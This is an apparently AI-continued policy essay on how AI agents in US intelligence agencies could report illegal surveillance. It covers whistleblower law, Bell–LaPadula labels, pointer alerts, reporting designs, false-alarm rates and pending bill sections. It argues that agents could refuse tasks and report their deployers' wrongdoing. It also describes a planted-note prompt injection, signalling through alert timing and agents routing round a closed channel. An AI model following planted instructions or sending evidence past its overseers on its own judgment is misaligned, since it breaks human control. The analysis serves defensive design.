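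The inspector general of the intelligence community can also take ordinary complaints from "any person". In federal statutes, "person" normally covers companies and associations as well as individuals, and the general definition does not mention software. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court read similar wording narrowly, holding that an AI system could not be an inventor because patent law requires an "individual", meaning a human being. No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent is a "person" who can complain to an inspector general, but a court would probably rule that it is not.

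Inspectors general can open an inquiry without a complaint, so their offices could treat an agent's alert as a lead, much as an auditor follows up a warning from accounting software. But the alert would not carry the legal consequences of an employee's complaint.

| Question | Enacted law | Inference for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start the urgent-concern deadlines? | An employee, or a contractor's employee, who intends to report to Congress | The agent's report starts no deadline until a person adopts it |
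| Who may complain to the intelligence community's inspector general? | "Any person" | Probably only people and organizations, though the office can follow up an alert |
| Who is protected from reprisal? | Employees and contractors' employees who make a protected disclosure | Managers may delete or retrain the agent, but may not punish the person who adopts its report |
| Who can be punished for an unauthorized disclosure? | People who act wilfully or, under one clause, with gross negligence | The people who instructed, configured or supervised the agent |

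Congress wrote these laws with people in mind, and a court could disagree with any of the inferences.

The agent's report can therefore go through the urgent-concern procedure only if a cleared human adopts it. She would open the underlying records, decide whether she believes the allegation, and file it as her own complaint. No statute describes this step, but it follows from the word "employee". She should not just forward the agent's text, because the reprisal laws protect a disclosure only if she reasonably believes it shows wrongdoing. If she never looked at the records, she would have to argue that trusting the software was reasonable.

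Adoption moves the risk of retaliation onto her, and some people will decline. It also requires someone who already has access to everything the agent used, and in a small compartment that may be only the programme's own staff.

If an agent sends its report to a colleague who isn't cleared to read it, that colleague could take it to an intelligence inspector general under the 2024 protection for people who come across secrets they weren't cleared to see. The protection would not excuse whoever let the agent send the report.

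### Who answers for an improper disclosure?

Prosecutors cannot jail a model, so after a leak they would look for a person to charge. The easiest case is a user who tells an agent to send a secret file to a reporter. She has used the agent as a tool, and section 793 applies to her just as it would if she had emailed the file herself.

Blame is harder to assign when nobody asked for the disclosure. Suppose an official gives an agent an unrestricted email tool and a prompt telling it to follow its conscience, and the agent sends a recording to someone outside the compartment. The official did not wilfully disclose anything, but prosecutors could try the rarely used gross-negligence clause, and his agency could discipline him for ordinary negligence under the executive order on classified information. He would struggle to claim surprise, since Anthropic warned customers in 2025 about prompts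 that invite bold action. An official who had tested a restricted channel and checked every recipient would have a much better defence.

The developer's position is the least clear. The government could end the company's contract or sue for breach, but a criminal case would need evidence that someone at the company acted with the required state of mind. Slavkovik and colleagues conclude that the law still has to settle liability for wrongful whistleblowing by machines, including who bears it.

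They also ask whether the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who delegate reporting to an agent, or engineers who build agents that can report. US intelligence law leaves the same question open. Section 3234 protects an employee who makes a disclosure, but writing software that will later make one is not obviously a disclosure. If an NSA engineer built a reporting channel and her manager then moved her to a worse job, she might have no claim.

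### The Bell–LaPadula rule

Half a century ago, computer scientists worked out a rule for moving secrets between people with different access. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), written for the research organization MITRE, gave the first version of a mathematical model of security in shared computers. Bell and LaPadula added the part about writing data in later work.

In the model, every document and every user has a label made up of a classification level and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. A user may read a document only if the user's label dominates the document's. A user may write only to a place whose label dominates the user's own, which stops someone from copying a Top Secret passage into a Secret file.

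Suppose a report draws on *n* sources, with levels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ and sets of compartments C₁ to Cₙ. Its label is:

> level = max(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ)
>
> compartments = C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

The symbol ∪ means that the sets are combined. The report may go only to a recipient who is cleared for at least that level and all of those compartments. The recipient must also have a need to know, which the label does not record.

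The 40 recordings that the agent sorts for the analyst's agency are in compartment A, which protects the interception technique. The agent also uses location records in compartment B to find out where the speakers were. It finds 31 calls in which a speaker was in the United States and the file contains no court-order number. All the sources are Top Secret, so the report is Top Secret and carries the markings for both A and B.

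The agent's supervisor has a Top Secret clearance and access to A and B, so he may receive the report. An investigator in the inspector general's office has the same clearance but access only to A, so she may not. If the supervisor ordered the interceptions, the rule allows the agent to report to the suspect but not to the investigator.

Leaving out the location records would not solve this, because the evidence of illegality comes from combining the two compartments. A report based only on A could state that 31 calls had no court-order number, but that may be lawful if all the speakers were foreigners abroad.

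Language models add a further difficulty, because whatever a model has read during a session can influence what it writes next in ways that are hard to see. A cautious system would therefore label everything the agent writes in that session with A and B, even a sentence unrelated to either. To produce a report that contained only A, the agency would have to start a new session with only the A files.

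### Sending a pointer

The agent could instead cause a pointer to go to the investigator, a message that identifies a record without describing it:

> Record 58214 may show a violation of law. An inspector general should review it.

An investigator for the intelligence community's inspector general can then use that office's right of access to request the record. Once the agency admits her to B, her label dominates the report's label, so she can read all of it.

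A pointer is safe at a lower classification level only if an official with classification authority has approved its form beforehand, because even the existence of a record can be secret. The number should be random and come from a series that many programmes share, because an investigator would learn from a number such as "B-0417" that there is a compartment called B. Measured the same way as summary-only reports, a fixed sentence with a random number reveals little beyond the report's existence and arrival time.

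Strictly, though, the Bell–LaPadula rule forbids even this message, because its author has read B and the investigator has not. Designers of secure systems handle such cases by exempting a "trusted" program from the rule after people have examined it closely. A language model is a poor candidate for the exemption because nobody can check in advance everything it might write.

A small separate program would be better suited to sending the alert. The agent would store its full report under both compartments and give the program only a yes. The program would pick the random number, attach it to the report and send the approved sentence. It would be short enough for reviewers to read every line. The agent could still convey information through the timing and number of its alerts, so the program should send them once a day and limit how many it sends. The program could also deposit a cryptographic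 commitment to the report, so the investigator could later check that nobody had changed it.

The rule also depends on the labels staying accurate. McLean (1987) tested the model with an imaginary "System Z", in which the computer responds to any access request by lowering every label to the lowest level and then granting access. System Z satisfies the model's definition of security but protects nothing. Banning label changes would exclude it, but McLean thought this would make the model too restrictive to use.

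For reporting wrongdoing, the danger is the opposite change, raising a label. The day after the pointer arrives, a manager could move record 58214 into a new compartment, C, and lock the investigator out again. The confidentiality rule allows this because raising a label does not leak anything. The channel should therefore record the label at the time of the report and notify the inspector general whenever someone changes it.

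### Four ways to build the channel

An agency could connect an agent to any of four recipients, including none at all for the time being.

| Design | Input | Recipient | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse and record | The task's files and instructions | An auditor who later reads the log | Nobody reads the log, or the manager controls it |
| Alert the supervisor | The full report | A supervisor with access to A and B | He ordered the conduct, or he does nothing |
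| Write to an inspector general's mailbox on the same network | The full report if the investigator has A and B, otherwise a pointer | A cleared investigator | She never gets access to B, or false reports bury the true one |
| Alert the developer's cleared staff | A transcript, or a warning from the company's safety software | Engineers with access to A and B | They have no need to know, or the company fears losing the contract |

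Under **refuse and record**, the agent stops work and writes down what it found, at the same classification as the files. This option carries the least risk of a leak because the evidence stays where it was and nobody new sees it. People should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them, because officials may destroy evidence, as John Crane alleged they did with records relevant to Thomas Drake's defence. The log is useful only if somebody outside the programme has a duty to read it.

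**Alerting the supervisor** works well for mistakes. If the programme is collecting calls because someone set a filter wrongly, the supervisor can correct it the same afternoon, and a formal inquiry would only delay the fix. But if the supervisor ordered the collection, alerting him reveals that evidence exists. The agent should therefore write its log entry before it sends him anything.

Sending the report to **the inspector general's mailbox** takes the decision away from the programme. The mailbox is on the same network, so the report does not have to move to a less secure one. Software outside the model should label every message and check that the recipient has the right access. The mailbox's administrators need the same access as the recipient, or must be unable to open its contents, so that no uncleared technician can read the report.

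An attacker might also try to extract privileged information through the mailbox. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that a reporting valve could give outsiders a way to do this. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, wrote with the NSA and other US, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a general form of this attack. In a "confused deputy" attack, someone with few permissions manipulates an agent that has many.

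A colleague with access only to A might plant a note in a file telling the agent that a B record proves a crime and must go to a "special investigator", who is actually the colleague. If the agent can choose the address, it might send him the record. If it can only send reports to an address set by the inspector general's office, the worst he can do is cause a false report. The guidance also warns against checking permissions only at start-up, because an investigator who lost her access to A in March could then still receive A reports in June.

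**The developer's cleared staff** are outside the manager's chain of command and better placed than an investigator to tell a real discovery from a malfunction. But even a cleared engineer must have a need to know before seeing a particular record. Repairing a model might qualify, but judging whether a surveillance programme is legal is much less likely to. The company also has a commercial reason to keep quiet, as Anthropic's exclusion from government work suggests.

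One legal advantage of this design is that it shows the evidence to a human who can file a report. If the developer is a contractor to an intelligence agency, its employees may submit an urgent concern themselves. Section 701 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's pending intelligence bill would create a pilot programme for sharing secrets with AI companies' cleared staff, but it would not help here because companies could use those secrets only to counter malicious foreign activity.

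It is probably best for the agent to refuse and make a record every time, then send the inspector general a pointer to the record, or the full report if the investigator is cleared for it. It is also useful to report apparent mistakes and malfunctions to the supervisor and the developer, but neither should be the only recipient.

Whoever receives the report, the agent should report what it observed and leave the legal conclusion to a person. An investigator can check a statement such as "31 of 40 calls have a speaker in the United States and no court-order number on file". "The programme is illegal" may be wrong if a valid order exists in a compartment the agent cannot access.

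### When the deployer is the wrongdoer

Pistillo and colleagues count AI whistleblowing among the insider risks that agencies should test for and block. Their concern could extend to every design that lets an agent send evidence past its user. Such an agent might mistake a lawful programme for wrongdoing, follow a planted instruction or learn to decide for itself whether to report.

The main reply is that the deployer chose the recipient beforehand, so a report to a cleared investigator over an approved system is not an unauthorized disclosure. The agent might report when it shouldn't, but it cannot choose to send the report to anyone else, such as a newspaper.

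This is a good answer to the charge of leaking. It is less reassuring if the deployer is breaking the law, because the deployer can usually close a channel it has authorized.

Whether the reporting channel works depends largely on who within the deployer is responsible for the wrongdoing. If it is the programme's manager, the channel can still work as long as he does not control it. On an ordinary system he might write the agent's instructions and choose its tools, so he could disable reporting by adding one sentence to the instructions. An agency that wanted the channel to work would give the inspector general control of those settings and prevent the manager from seeing which sessions produced a report.

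An agency head who is responsible for the wrongdoing can order the agent's channel to the inspector general disconnected. An agent that then found another way to send the evidence would pose exactly the danger described in the insider-risk argument. The agent would have to limit itself to refusing to take part and keeping a record, even if its evidence were conclusive. Human employees have more protection, because an agency head cannot repeal their statutory right to file an urgent concern. Congress could protect an agent's channel similarly, but has not.

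The inspector general could at least make it hard to hide a closure of the channel. The small program could send a message of the same length at the same hour every day, whether or not there was anything to report. If a message failed to arrive, the inspector general would know to ask why within a day. The fixed length and schedule would also keep anyone watching the network from learning which days produced a report. An agency head could still shut the channel, but he would have to do it openly and give a reason.

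An agent watching for misconduct could also harm honest employees. It may mistake an analyst who copies 31 recordings into a complaint for someone preparing a leak. If its alert goes to her manager, he learns about her complaint before the inspector general does. Alerts about employees who handle evidence of wrongdoing should therefore go to the inspector general's office, which may be expecting the evidence.

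### Nine true reports and a thousand false ones

If serious violations are rare, even a fairly accurate agent would send mostly false alarms. Suppose agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks, of which 10 involve a serious violation. If they detect 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly report 0.1 per cent of the other tasks, they will send 9 correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has published such rates for classified systems.

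> true reports = 10 × 0.9 = 9
>
> false reports = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
>
> share of reports that are true = 9 / 1,009 ≈ 0.9 per cent

An investigator would read about 111 false reports for every true one. At half an hour each, the reports from a million agent tasks would take one person nearly 13 weeks to read. The six intelligence inspectors general in the Government Accountability Office's 2020 study together received about 2,900 complaints a year. A million agent tasks would add about a third as many, and a busy agency might complete a million tasks in much less than a year.

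The result depends heavily on how common violations are. With 1,000 violations among the million tasks instead of 10, the same agents would produce 900 true reports and 999 false ones, so nearly half the reports would be true. An agency that believes it rarely breaks the law will expect mostly false alarms, but if it breaks the law more often than it believes, a larger share of the reports will be true than it expects.

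Making the agent more cautious reduces the load but loses some true reports:

| Setting | True reports | False reports | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9 | About 1,000 | 1 |
| 60% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 6 | About 100 | 4 |
| 90% detection and 0.1% false alarms, then a second check that keeps 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones | About 8 | About 50 | About 2 |

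The second check seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, but only if its mistakes are independent of the agent's. Another copy of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes. Slavkovik and colleagues propose screening out claims that are incoherent or that reliable evidence contradicts. That would catch an invented recording, but it would miss the most likely error on a classified network, which is mistaking a lawful programme for an illegal one because its court order is in another compartment. Everything the agent can see would be consistent with its claim.

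A human reviewer should sort the reports before anyone opens a formal investigation, because she can look for that order. She could start by grouping reports that concern the same programme and have the same cause. If there are 300 in a group, she can find the legal authority once and answer them together. She should close only the reports that the authority covers, because a programme with a valid order can still exceed it.

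The reviewers create a security problem. Someone who sorts alerts from 20 programmes may need access to 20 compartments, and compartments exist largely to prevent anyone from knowing that much. The inspector general could instead place one reviewer with each group of related programmes and have her pass on only the alerts she finds serious. This limits how much a single disloyal reviewer could give away, but if a reviewer carelessly dismisses a serious alert, nobody else may ever see the evidence.

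Boredom may be the larger risk, because a reviewer who has dismissed 111 alerts in a row will be quick to dismiss the next. The inspector general could mix in fictional violations, kept apart from real intelligence, to see whether she notices them. The same method would measure how well the agents detect violations. If they detected 90 of 100 fictional ones, their true detection rate for cases of that kind would probably be between 83 and 94 per cent. The rate for real cases could be lower, because real wrongdoers try harder to hide what they are doing.

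### Official guidance on agentic AI

The Australian Signals Directorate guidance advises organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. The NSA (2026) co-published it on 30 April and noted that it covers the defence sector. Using an agent to sort Top Secret recordings plainly goes against that advice. But the Defense Department announced its agreements for AI on classified networks in May, so it evidently does not regard the guidance as a ban.

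An agency that followed the advice strictly would have no AI agent that could discover the illegal interceptions. That choice is coherent and avoids most of the problems above. If an agency has already decided to use agents where they could discover such things, the guidance on limiting permissions fits the mailbox design quite well, because the agent needs permission only to send one kind of message to one address.

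Human approval is more awkward. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended it for "high-impact or sensitive actions", and in August its notice about an agent's unintended behaviour (2026) again advised keeping a human in the loop. A report of illegality is certainly sensitive. But if the approver is the agent's user, and that user ordered the interceptions as a manager, he can veto the report about himself. To keep a human in control without giving the suspect a veto, the inspector general's office could approve the form of the message once, in advance, and have its own staff review the messages it receives.

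### Sections 703 and 705 of the intelligence bill

Section 703 of S. 4615, the Senate Intelligence Committee's pending bill, would give the intelligence agencies their first detailed statutory rules on AI agents. It defines an agentic system as one that works out the steps needed to reach an objective and can carry them out directly on information systems, data or outside services. It excludes software that only gives a human information or advice. The definition would not cover a model that warns its user about the recordings, but it probably would if the model were connected to an inspector general's mailbox.

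Within a year of enactment, the Director of National Intelligence would have to review whether the agencies' access controls are adequate for AI agents. Until the review is complete, the Director could not let departments outside the intelligence community use its information in their agents. Agents at the NSA could keep working during the review. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill assigns the review to the intelligence community's chief AI officer instead, but the bill's text would take precedence.

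The review would examine how agents identify themselves as non-human, how they receive clearance entitlements, and whether each action can be traced to "a cleared individual" for whom the agent is acting. Tracing would help settle who is responsible for a bad disclosure, but it could also undermine legitimate reporting. If the agent is working for the manager when it finds the interceptions, a simple tracing system would record the report as his action and might notify him. The Director's later policy could avoid this by treating reports as actions on behalf of the inspector general.

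In writing that policy, the Director would have to consider requiring logs of what agents do to intelligence information, monitoring for unexpected behaviour, and ways to reverse unauthorized actions. Logs would help an investigator reconstruct how the agent reached its conclusion. The power to reverse actions needs more care, because a manager could call the agent's report unauthorized and recall it before anyone read it. The bill requires the Director only to consider these measures, and the Director could have a conflict of interest, since an agent covered by the policy might report the Director.

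Section 705 of the bill would require the Director to tell the congressional intelligence committees about new uses of AI before they begin. The Director would send a classified report within 90 days of enactment and every 180 days after that, until the section expired in October 2032. Each report would cover novel uses that an agency was considering for the following year, including high-impact uses and any that would break a restriction in the agency's inventory of AI systems.

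If a committee learned in April that the NSA planned to have AI agents sort intercepted calls, it could ask who would receive an agent's report of a violation. It is better to ask this before the agents find one. But the agency's reports to the committee would describe plans, and an agency running an illegal programme would have good reason to describe them vaguely.

None of the bill's AI provisions creates a route for an agent to report wrongdoing. The incident-tracking process in Section 703 would cover compromises of AI systems, such as a stolen password or a corrupted model. The House's annual defence bill would similarly create a Defense Department programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. An employee could use that programme to report a malfunctioning agent, but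 an agent that found 31 illegal interceptions would still depend on an inspector general choosing to give it a mailbox.
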